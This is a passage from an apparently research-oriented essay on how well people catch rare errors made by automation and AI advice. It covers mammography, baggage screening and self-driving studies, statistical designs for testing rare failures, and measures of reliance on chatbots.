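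Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Readers missed about 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed a much smaller percentage. Because the images were the same, the difference can't be explained by the cancers being harder to see in normal work. However, the radiologists may also have been more careful in the later session because they knew it was a test.

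People can also overlook a danger because it is rarer than other dangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper on that study, found that detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the difference. An AI's most dangerous errors may likewise be rare among many ordinary ones.

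Unlike the earlier searches, those in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) included a simulated detection aid, which drew a red box around suspicious areas. The 24 participants had no medical experience and were trained to find one type of cancer. Each person searched a set of 200 images, half of which had a cancer, and a set of 5,000, of which 2% did. Both sets contained 100 cancers. In each set, the aid drew its box around 60 cancers, put it in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20.

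The aid was therefore equally good at finding cancers in both sets, but 21% of the images without a box contained a cancer when cancer was common, compared with only 0.5% when it was rare.

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images without a box that contained a cancer | 20 of 96 | 20 of 3,750 |
| Cancers missed, box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Cancers missed, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
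| Cancers missed, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| False alarms, no box | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Average time to dismiss a healthy image, no box | 0.87 seconds | 0.67 seconds |

If the absence of a box counts as advice that the image is safe, people caught 98% of wrong "safe" advice when such advice was less reliable and 74% when it was more reliable. A hospital that tested its staff only with the less reliable advice would conclude that they almost never missed a cancer the aid had overlooked.

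The aid may also have made people worse at finding the cancers it missed. In a separate experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 24 people searched for the same cancer without any aid and missed 10.2% of cases when it appeared in 2% of images. People with the aid missed about 11.5% of all 100 rare cancers, so the aid's correct boxes did not make up for the extra misses on the other cancers. But the two groups were made up of different people, and those with the aid searched five times as many images, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

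### A dangerous failure after half an hour of good service

Victor and colleagues tested whether people with long experience of reliable automation respond to a danger they can plainly see. All 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees, and each spent 30 minutes on a test track supervising a car that steered itself behind another vehicle. The lead vehicle then swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

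In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only general instructions to supervise, and the car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver started steering before the car braked.

The other two experiments used a car that would not avoid the obstacle. Drivers received clearer instructions about the car's limitations, and reminders if they looked away too much. The reminders kept drivers watching the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

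Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not clearly help either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it, but these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The type of obstacle made no clear difference, although *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier with the inflatable car than with the bag.

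Pipkorn and colleagues also compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Almost all those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them about its limitations. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers.

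These experiments show that watching the automation is not enough if people expect it to deal with the danger. Nobody drove a less reliable car for comparison, so we can't conclude that people crash more often when failures are rarer. The 16 drivers in the second experiment had already seen the car fail once, when it drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes. Five of them (31%) still crashed, compared with 16 of 60 (27%) in the third experiment, so one recent failure did not obviously make drivers more wary.

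### Deliberately wrong advice from AI

Experiments with AI advice have mostly tested whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they follow it more when it is rare. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, is typical. The radiologists first read ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, which established the supposed AI's credibility, and then read 40 cases, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that all three groups of readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Moderately experienced readers rated 24.8% of those cases correctly, compared with 81.3% when the suggestion was correct.

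Every reader saw the same 30% error rate, far above that of most systems in clinical use. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, radiologists would do even worse at catching the errors of a more accurate system. But the experiment did not test this, and radiologists might also be more careful with real patients than in an experiment with simulated advice.

Later studies used advice from language models or similar systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports signs of overreliance in a randomised simulation where doctors received suggestions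 while talking to the patient.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy compared with no AI advice. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. Results from a single error rate cannot show how the rarity of errors affects professionals.

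Two experiments did vary how often the AI was wrong, but neither settles how this affects people's reliance on it. Peters and Scharlau changed the accuracy of their advice in the same order for everyone, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, with only six people at each level. With simple "danger" or "safe" alarms, people's d′ for finding threats rose with the aid's reliability. It would also rise if people merely copied the aid, so the result does not show how many of the aid's errors they caught.

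### Studies that find no effect, or too little reliance

People do not always miss more cancers when masses are rare. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 24 people looked for eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign, with the detection aid. When the aid drew no box, they missed 13.5% of cancers if half the images had a mass and 16.3% if only 4% did, a difference that was not significant. A different group did the same task without the aid and missed 8.5% when half the images had a mass and 20.0% when only 4% did.

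The people with the aid also raised many false alarms, reporting a mass in about 30% of healthy images without a box, whether masses were common or rare. They were unsure what they were looking for and remained willing to report almost anything suspicious, so rarity did little to make them more reluctant.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. A 2003 clinical study by Gur and colleagues, which Kunar and colleagues describe, also found that the frequency of abnormalities had little effect on radiologists' performance. But Gur and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, which would not change if radiologists missed more abnormalities only because they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

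A real-world trial found little sign that doctors copy AI assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which clinical notes came from doctors who had help from a chatbot. The classifier did hardly better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a few dangerous errors copied into a large set of notes would not be enough for a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

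In other experiments, people used AI too little. When Kunar let 20 participants choose whether to see the detection aid's marks, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found the most under-use with the most reliable aids. This is compatible with the finding that people catch fewer failures when failures are rare. As an aid improves, people may check it less, and so miss more of its errors, while still relying on it less than would be best for accuracy.

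### How much of the decline is reasonable?

The best criterion rises as errors become rarer, so even an ideal reviewer's catch rate falls. The table shows this catch rate for a reviewer who has a d′ of 2.0, like A and B, and always uses the best criterion.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Best catch rate if both mistakes are equally bad | Best catch rate if accepting an error is 100 times as bad |
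|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 46% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 44% |

A falling catch rate need not mean more harm, either. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer in the middle column would accept about 54 errors from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but only nine from one that is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer and the AI would both be doing what they should for accuracy, although the human check would add almost nothing at the lower error rate.

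By this standard, participants in the detection-aid experiment relied too little on the AI. In the set with few cancers, someone who dismissed every image without a box would have made 20 mistakes in 3,750 images. Participants made about 80, missing around five cancers and raising about 75 false alarms. Even with a 26% miss rate, they were already sacrificing accuracy to find more cancers. No hospital would want them to dismiss every unmarked image, though, because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

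If people weigh how much a failure matters against how likely it is, they should catch more rare failures when those failures matter more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones faster and more accurately than equal rewards. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. People therefore respond to how much a target matters, though perhaps not enough.

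How much checking is reasonable also depends on what people know about the AI. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about the drawbacks of a detection aid made them depend on it less while preserving its benefits. Peters and Scharlau's general warning had no such effect, possibly because it gave people nothing specific to act on.

The drivers who crashed are harder to defend. They had to supervise the car, and the researchers had told them that it might not respond to objects in its lane. Steering around a garbage bag unnecessarily would have been only a minor inconvenience. Their trust was reasonable given the previous 30 minutes, but that drive was poor evidence of how the car would handle a situation it had not yet faced.

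### Telling the explanations apart

People may catch a smaller share of the AI's failures when failures are rare because they look less carefully, because they use a stricter criterion for overriding the AI, or because the remaining failures are harder to see. These explanations lead to different predictions. Looking less carefully or using a stricter criterion may be reasonable or careless, depending on how much effort checking takes and how much harm each kind of error does.

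| Explanation | What should happen as failures become rarer |
|---|---|
| Less looking | People spend less time on each case and check fewer details |
| Stricter criterion | People override less right advice as well as less wrong advice, and d′ stays the same |
| Harder failures | Experts without the AI also find the remaining failures difficult, and people catch any given failure equally often whether failures are common or rare |
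| Reasonable response to a low error rate | People look more carefully or override more when accepting an error becomes more costly |

There is good evidence that people look less when failures are rare. Eye-tracking research cited by Kunar and colleagues found that people missed most rare targets because they stopped searching before their eyes reached them. The flight-simulator results are consistent with this, since people detected failures well when they had nothing else to do. But in other search experiments, forcing people to slow down did not eliminate the problem, and the drivers who crashed were already looking at the obstacle.

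Researchers have also found that people become more reluctant to report rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms, as a stricter criterion predicts. They also look at fewer objects in each bag, so both explanations can be true.

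A stricter criterion cannot fully explain the results of the detection-aid experiment. When the aid drew no box, people missed far more cancers if cancer was rare, but their false-alarm rate did not fall. Their average rates correspond to a d′ of about 4.5 when cancer was common and 2.7 when it was rare. If only their criterion had changed, false alarms would have dropped to almost none as misses rose by that much. People also spent less time on healthy images, which suggests that they were searching less thoroughly.

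A simpler cause is pressing the wrong key out of habit. In the experiment without an aid, Kunar and colleagues let participants correct a response on the next trial if they noticed a slip. This reduced misses of rare cancers from 18.5% to 10.2%. An organisation whose staff approve hundreds of correct outputs in a row might prevent some errors by making approvals easy to undo.

The timing of the aid may matter too. In an experiment with cancers in 10% of images, Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, if they searched each image before seeing the aid's marks. But Kunar also cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in this first search than when they had no aid, so expecting the marks may weaken even a judgement made before seeing them.

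In a laboratory, researchers can easily control for difficulty by showing the same cancer when cancers are common and when they are rare. At work, rare failures are often also unusual or subtle. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that drivers' response times to steering failures depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy the drivers were. A severe steering failure is usually easy to notice, but a dangerous wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a correct one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

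When a hospital upgrades its AI, the new system usually makes fewer errors, the remaining errors are probably harder to catch, and staff have less reason to look for them. If staff then catch a smaller share of the errors, the hospital cannot tell from its ordinary records which change is responsible. To find out whether rarity is the cause, it would have to compare how often staff catch equally difficult errors when errors are common and when they are rare.

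## Test designs that make rare failures measurable

Reviewer A catches none of ten high-stakes failures and reviewer B catches eight. Ten failures are enough to tell the two apart, but too few to estimate either one's catch rate precisely. If A's long-run catch rate were 31%, A would still have a 2.5% chance of catching none of ten, so the exact 95% confidence interval for A's rate runs from 0 to 31%. The interval for B runs from 44% to 97%, so B may catch nearly all of the AI's dangerous errors or accept more than half of them.

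Detecting smaller differences between reviewers takes many more failures. Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of high-stakes failures and another catches 70%. Each reviewer would have to face about 90 failures to give the test an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one case in 100 is a high-stakes failure, as in the invented data, each would have to review about 9,000 cases.

### Showing that someone rarely misses

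A hospital may want evidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than 5% of the AI's dangerous errors. If the reviewer's true acceptance rate for these errors is p, the chance of accepting none out of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer does accept none, the hospital can rule out a given p with 95% confidence when this chance is below 5%. For p = 5%, that takes 59 dangerous errors, or about 5,900 cases if the AI makes one in every 100 cases.

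By the statistical rule of three, if none of n failures is missed, the true miss rate p is probably below 3/n. The bound comes from setting the chance of no misses, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Failures faced, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate | Rule of three | Cases needed at 1 failure in 100 |
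|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 30,000 |

(The limit for ten failures is 26% here and 31% for reviewer A because A's interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the table puts the whole 5% at one end.)

Many good reviewers would fail a test that requires a perfect record. Someone who accepts only 2% of dangerous errors has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the hospital allows one miss, it needs to test 93 dangerous errors to support the same conclusion.

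### A hundred people and the same ten failures

Testing more people does not solve the problem if they all see the same failures. If a hundred people each judge the same ten failures, they make 1,000 decisions, but the results still depend on how hard those ten are to judge, and another ten might be much easier.

Suppose that people are equally skilled, and that 80% of them catch each easy failure but only 20% catch each hard one. If half of the failures are easy, people catch 50% on average. Treating the 1,000 decisions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 53% for the average catch rate. Allowing for the differences between failures widens it to about 31% to 69%, as wide as the interval from 27 independent decisions. Another 900 people judging the same failures would hardly narrow it.

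The general formula shows why:

variance of the average catch rate = V(people)/I + V(failures)/J + V(rest)/(I × J)

where I is the number of people, J is the number of failures, and each V is the variance from that source. Adding people does nothing to the second term. If the hospital instead drew each person's ten failures at random from a pool of 200, the 1,000 decisions would give an interval of about 45% to 55%.

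Researchers can estimate these variances with a mixed-effects model, such as

log odds of catching a failure = overall level + person effect + failure effect

The model treats both the people and the failures as samples from larger populations, so its interval applies to new people facing new failures. If the model had effects only for people, the interval would apply to new people facing the same ten failures. Under any model, ten failures give only a rough idea of how much failures vary.

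Radiology researchers have long dealt with this problem in studies where several readers judge the same set of images. In its 2022 guidance on computer-aided detection devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study with 17 radiologists and 500 cases, cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, so that results generalise to other readers and cases.

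### Planted failures in live work

Airports have the best-established system for testing people on rare dangers. Security officers rarely see a real bomb, so threat image projection software shows them stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs as they screen passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the planted images make threats less rare, give officers feedback and show how many threats each officer catches. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

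The European Union's 2015 aviation security regulation sets out how the system should work. Nothing may warn officers that a planted image is coming. Afterwards, a message tells them whether they caught it. They also get a message if they flag a bag that contains no planted threat, so they know the alarm was not a test. Administrators can adjust how often planted images appear. Some systems show an image of a whole bag instead of adding a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer should not see the same whole-bag image twice within 12 months. For on-the-job training, the library must contain at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles.

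Planting images of threats produces far more data than real threats could. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the system had shown each stored threat image an average of 376 times in a year. Officers caught 88% of the planted images.

However, 51 officers who rated 600 of the images judged that 34% looked unrealistic, either because they had visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or because they showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. If officers caught every unrealistic image, an overall detection rate of 88% would mean that they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Officers might also learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons.

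To test reliance on AI, an organisation has to plant dangerous cases that come with wrong AI advice. It could reuse cases in which the AI really failed, but there may be few of these, and staff may remember them. It could also take dangerous cases that the AI recognised and change the advice to "safe". These are easier to find, but they may also be easier for people to recognise, so the test could overestimate how many real failures people would catch.

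A planted case must also not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal work, gave each one a fictitious name and number, and kept the readings out of official records. They revealed that a case was planted only if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

Planting 50 cancers raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. At the natural rate, the radiologists would have had to read about 17,000 mammograms to see as many. But only one radiologist read each planted case, so each saw three or four of the cancers on average, far too few to assess individual radiologists. The group as a whole missed 15 of the 50, and even that miss rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the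 method for routine quality checks, which would accumulate more cases over time.

The other 50 planted mammograms were normal. A test of reliance on AI likewise needs both correct and incorrect "safe" labels to distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who is suspicious of everything.

### Enriched case sets

An organisation that cannot interfere with live work can assemble a separate test set with an unusually high share of failures. This is called enrichment and is common in radiology. The FDA notes that when a disease is very rare, a trial in actual clinical conditions may need too many patients to be practical. It accepts studies of past cases, enriched with diseased patients, as a possible substitute. It also describes a "stress test", which adds cases that are harder than usual but still within the device's intended use.

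Enrichment makes a study more efficient, but it cannot produce failures that have never occurred. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* compared AI systems with radiologists at spotting misplaced tubes and lines, using a pool of 4,813 chest X-rays. Only ten of these showed a misplaced breathing tube and 38 a misplaced feeding tube. The test set of 377 images included all 48. Because it had only ten misplaced breathing tubes, the results for them are as imprecise as those for A and B.

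A test of overtrust needs cases the AI gets wrong, because people can accept wrong advice only when the AI gives it. The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the device performed on them. That makes sense in a study of whether a device helps doctors overall, since a set full of its mistakes would make the device look worse than it is. The organisation can still include such cases in a test of overtrust if it reports the results for each kind of case separately and never presents the average over the test set as performance at work.

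The FDA requires a study to have enough cases for statistically significant results in a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes claims about that subgroup. A study can therefore follow the guidance and still reveal very little about the few cases where an error would be most dangerous. An organisation concerned with high-stakes failures has to choose the sample size for those failures first.

### Sampling by severity and weighting the results

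Even if an organisation has plenty of AI errors to choose from, a random sample of them will contain few dangerous ones. The organisation can instead sort the errors by severity and test people on a fixed number of each kind. The mix of errors in the test then won't match real work, so the organisation has to weight the results by how often each kind occurs there.

Riz à Porta and colleagues handled planted images in a similar way. Officers missed only about one planted image in eight, so a random sample of 600 would have contained about 72 missed images. The researchers included 150 instead and corrected for the extra ones when calculating the percentages of unrealistic images. This kind of correction counts each missed image about half as much as an unweighted average would.

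For AI errors, the weighted result is

expected harm = Σ natural rate × acceptance rate × cost

where the sum runs over the kinds of error. The acceptance rate for each kind comes from the test, the natural rate from real work and the cost from the organisation's judgement of how much harm an accepted error does. Suppose a test finds that reviewers accept 30% of high-stakes failures and 12% of ordinary errors.

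| | High-stakes failures | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate per 1,000 cases | 1 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 12% |
| Cost of each accepted error | 100 | 1 |
| Expected harm per 1,000 cases | 30 | 4.8 |

High-stakes failures make up 2.4% of the AI's errors and cause 86% of the expected harm. The pooled over-reliance rate is (0.3 + 4.8) / 41, or 12%, almost the same as the rate for ordinary errors. If reviewers accepted every high-stakes failure, expected harm would triple, from 34.8 to 104.8, but the pooled rate would rise only to 14%.

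The same figures show how to divide up a test. To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible from a fixed number of test cases, the organisation should choose the number of each kind in proportion to

natural rate × cost × √(acceptance rate × (1 − acceptance rate))

This comes to about 46 for high-stakes failures and 13 for ordinary errors, so 78 of every 100 errors in the test should be high-stakes. A random sample of 100 errors would contain two or three high-stakes ones. The organisation does not know the acceptance rates before the test, but it can start by guessing them or running a small pilot.

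The natural rate may be harder to estimate than the acceptance rate. Suppose the hospital thoroughly checks 5,000 randomly chosen cases and finds five high-stakes failures. Its best estimate is one per 1,000, but the 95% interval is 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000. The expected harm from these failures could then range from about 10 to 70, even if the hospital knew the acceptance rate exactly.

The formula counts only accepted errors, so a full comparison must also include the loss from overriding correct advice, weighted in the same way.

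### Does a test full of failures make people more careful?

Weighting corrects for the mix of cases in a test but not for changes in how people behave. If people become more watchful because the test contains so many failures, they will accept the AI's advice less often than they would in normal use, and the weighted result will understate the harm. The FDA warns that enrichment "will likely alter reader performance" compared with clinical practice.

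In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in normal work but only 12% in the later session, where half the cases had cancer. Each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the later session, and seven were found by all six. Radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women in normal work (20% versus 27%), although this difference was not significant. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the later session, a difference that could be chance. The criterion was 0.16 in normal work and −0.28 in the later session. Radiologists may therefore have been no worse at recognising cancer in normal work, but more reluctant to report it.

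People can search the same images differently when they expect more abnormalities. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two studies in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The researchers told the radiologists in advance that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. The radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities, and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most. The reanalysis covers viewing time, so it does not show how much the extra time helped.

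In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, the radiology researcher David Gur and colleagues (2007) reanalysed an experiment in which 14 readers had looked for lung abnormalities that appeared at five different frequencies. The original analysis had shown no effect of frequency on the area under the curve. The new analysis showed that readers became more confident that an abnormality was present as abnormalities became rarer. Their confidence rose by about the same amount for abnormal and normal images, so the area under the curve hardly changed.

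The direction is surprising because readers who reported every image above a fixed level of confidence would have missed fewer abnormalities when these were rare, whereas Evans and colleagues found more misses. Readers may have rated each image by comparison with the others, which would make a slightly odd image stand out more among many normal ones. Rating confidence in an experiment also differs from deciding to call a patient back.

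*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also from Gur's group, compared nine radiologists' original clinical readings of mammograms with their readings of the same mammograms in an enriched laboratory study. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues, but the comparison may favour the clinic. A hospital often learns of a cancer because the first radiologist to read the mammogram called the patient back, so cancers that radiologists missed may be under-represented in the study. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem because both sets of readings were new. Radiologists may also try harder when a real patient depends on the answer, in which case a laboratory test would underestimate their clinical performance.

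A laboratory test can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people perform, and an organisation should not assume that performance on an enriched test is the best its staff can do.

### Keeping the test close to ordinary work

The most direct way to find out whether enrichment changes behaviour is to include a low-rate arm, a randomly chosen group that meets the same failures much less often. For example, 100 reviewers could each judge 300 cases with three failures, while another 100 judge 15 cases with the same three. If the first group catches fewer, the difference shows how much the enriched tests overstate people's ability to catch failures. Drawing each person's failures from a large pool would also keep the results from depending on a few unusual cases.

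This design can show how a group performs but not how an individual does, because three failures per person are too few. It also requires people to review many normal cases. Evans and colleagues thought a laboratory version impossible for mammography because radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal images. They also could not raise the frequency of cancer in the clinic to 50% without everyone noticing. Their comparison therefore changed both the setting and the frequency.

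People should not take the enriched test shortly before working in the low-rate arm. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research suggesting that a burst of frequent targets can improve people's later search for rare ones. Such a burst may be useful training, but it would hide the effect the low-rate arm is meant to measure.

Researchers can also place a failure late in a long run of correct advice, as in the driving experiments, where the obstacle appeared after half an hour. Only the first failure is a clean test, because anyone who notices it may be more suspicious afterwards. With one result per person, a study would need 59 people, all of whom catch the failure, to show that the group's miss rate is below 5%.

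People may also miss a late failure because they are tired. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examined radiology experiments with enriched case sets and found that readers gave abnormal images lower scores as a session went on. A comparison group can help separate tiredness from trust. This group works for just as long and faces the same late failure, but sees occasional errors in the AI's advice along the way. If both groups miss the late failure equally often, the long run of good advice is probably not the cause.

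Planting failures in live work avoids many of these problems, provided that reviewers can't tell which cases were planted. An organisation can check this by asking them to guess afterwards. If they guess better than chance, their catch rate on planted failures is probably higher than their catch rate on real ones. Reviewers can know that some cases are planted, as airport officers do, without knowing which ones.

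Planted cases can still change behaviour, especially if they are frequent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in the second experiment false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from normal images. A hospital that planted failures for only one month a year would overestimate how many failures its staff catch in the other eleven. If it planted them all year at a steady rate, the measurements would reflect the conditions in which its staff work, including any extra watchfulness and false alarms.

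How much to tell participants depends on the purpose of the test. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told participants that about half the lesions were malignant, so that they would not apply a threshold suited to a much lower rate. This is reasonable for comparing participants with and without AI, but it is a poor way to learn how many failures they would catch in work where failures are rare, because the announcement may make them look harder.

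### When the advice is almost always wrong

A test can even make nearly every piece of advice wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five such experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Some participants had no AI, while others could ask for the model's answer or, in the last experiment, saw it automatically.

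In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, and 6% and 3% when AI was available. The later experiments added payments for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
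| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI made people much more willing to answer, but they were right much less often. In Study 2, without payment, it also raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Payments led people to ask for advice less often and made those with AI more accurate, but those with AI still rarely declined to answer. As a result, paid participants in Study 4 who saw the AI's answers lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, compared with less than one cent for those without AI.

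These experiments reveal a kind of harm that data on acceptances and overrides alone do not show. Someone who would have said "I don't know" may instead give a confident wrong answer. In a hospital, a doctor who would have asked for a second opinion might not do so after seeing the AI's answer. An organisation can detect this only if it records declining or referring a case as a separate outcome.

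The design is efficient because almost every question tests how people respond to a failure. But it includes so little correct advice that it cannot show whether people tell correct advice from wrong advice, or how often they would accept errors from an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is reliable.

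They also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, so delegating could still have been sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly, and someone used to such models could reasonably expect the AI to help. The large rise in confidence is harder to defend, but whether it was justified also depends on what people had reason to expect.

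All 3,132 participants saw the same six questions, and the analyses compared people's average scores without allowing for differences between questions. The results should therefore hold for other people answering these questions, but they are weaker evidence about other topics. A small change in procedure may also have affected how often people declined to answer. Without AI or payment, people declined 17% of questions in Study 2, which asked for their confidence after every answer, and 32% to 44% in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged guessing.

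A follow-up could hide the same six questions among several hundred that the AI answers correctly. If people using the AI still almost never answered "I don't know" to those six, the finding would apply to the rare failures of a reliable system.

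## Measuring reliance on chatbots and agents

The over-reliance rate, RAIR and d′ all assume that the AI gives one answer, which is right or wrong, and that the person accepts or overrides it. A chatbot's reply may contain twenty claims, three of them false. The user often had no opinion beforehand and may not find out for months, if ever, whether the reply was right. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by running commands or sending messages, raises a different problem because it may ask its user for approval hundreds of times a day, and hardly any of those requests are dangerous.

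### What breaks with language models

Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why the usual measures don't work for language models. Conversations run over many turns, so there is no single moment when a person accepts or rejects advice, and early suggestions can shape how the person thinks about the whole problem. Replies are long and often partly right, so people may rely on one sentence and reject the next. People also use the same model to look up facts and to choose a career, and a career choice may have no correct answer to compare with.

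One proposal is to measure reliance at several levels of detail, such as how much of the model's text survives in the user's final draft, and to track it from turn to turn. Researchers would also record how often people click on sources, ask follow-up questions and feel confident in the result. Where no answer is clearly correct, they would judge reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted, checking weeks later if necessary. By this standard, people over-rely if they use the model and fail, and under-rely if they fail without it but could have succeeded only by using it.

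Fok and Weld's objection to grading reliance by outcomes applies here too. By this definition, someone who follows good advice about a job interview but loses the job to a stronger candidate has over-relied. So has someone who follows the model's advice and fails, even if they would have failed without it.

Other researchers ask people whether they intend to rely on a system. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard in an experiment with 134 industrial decision-makers. A dashboard makes no recommendations to accept, so the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each system for later decisions. Like trust ratings, these answers don't show whether participants would notice a wrong reply.

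### Scoring a reply claim by claim

The most direct adaptation is to treat each claim in a reply as a separate piece of advice:

claim-level over-reliance rate = wrong claims kept / wrong claims shown

Judging a reply as a whole hides the mix of correct and incorrect claims within it. If 5% of an AI's claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 40% of ten-claim replies contain at least one error, and rejecting all of those replies would discard a lot of correct information.

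*Is That Clear?* (2026) measured agreement by whole reply and by paragraph for 540 replies, 360 of which broke one of the task's requirements. Participants could use a reply unchanged or mark which of its three paragraphs needed changes. If a person marks one paragraph, their agreement is 0% by whole reply and 67% by paragraph. If the error is in one of the other two paragraphs, this counts as a rejection by whole reply even though the person kept the error. The researchers therefore also coded what participants asked to change.

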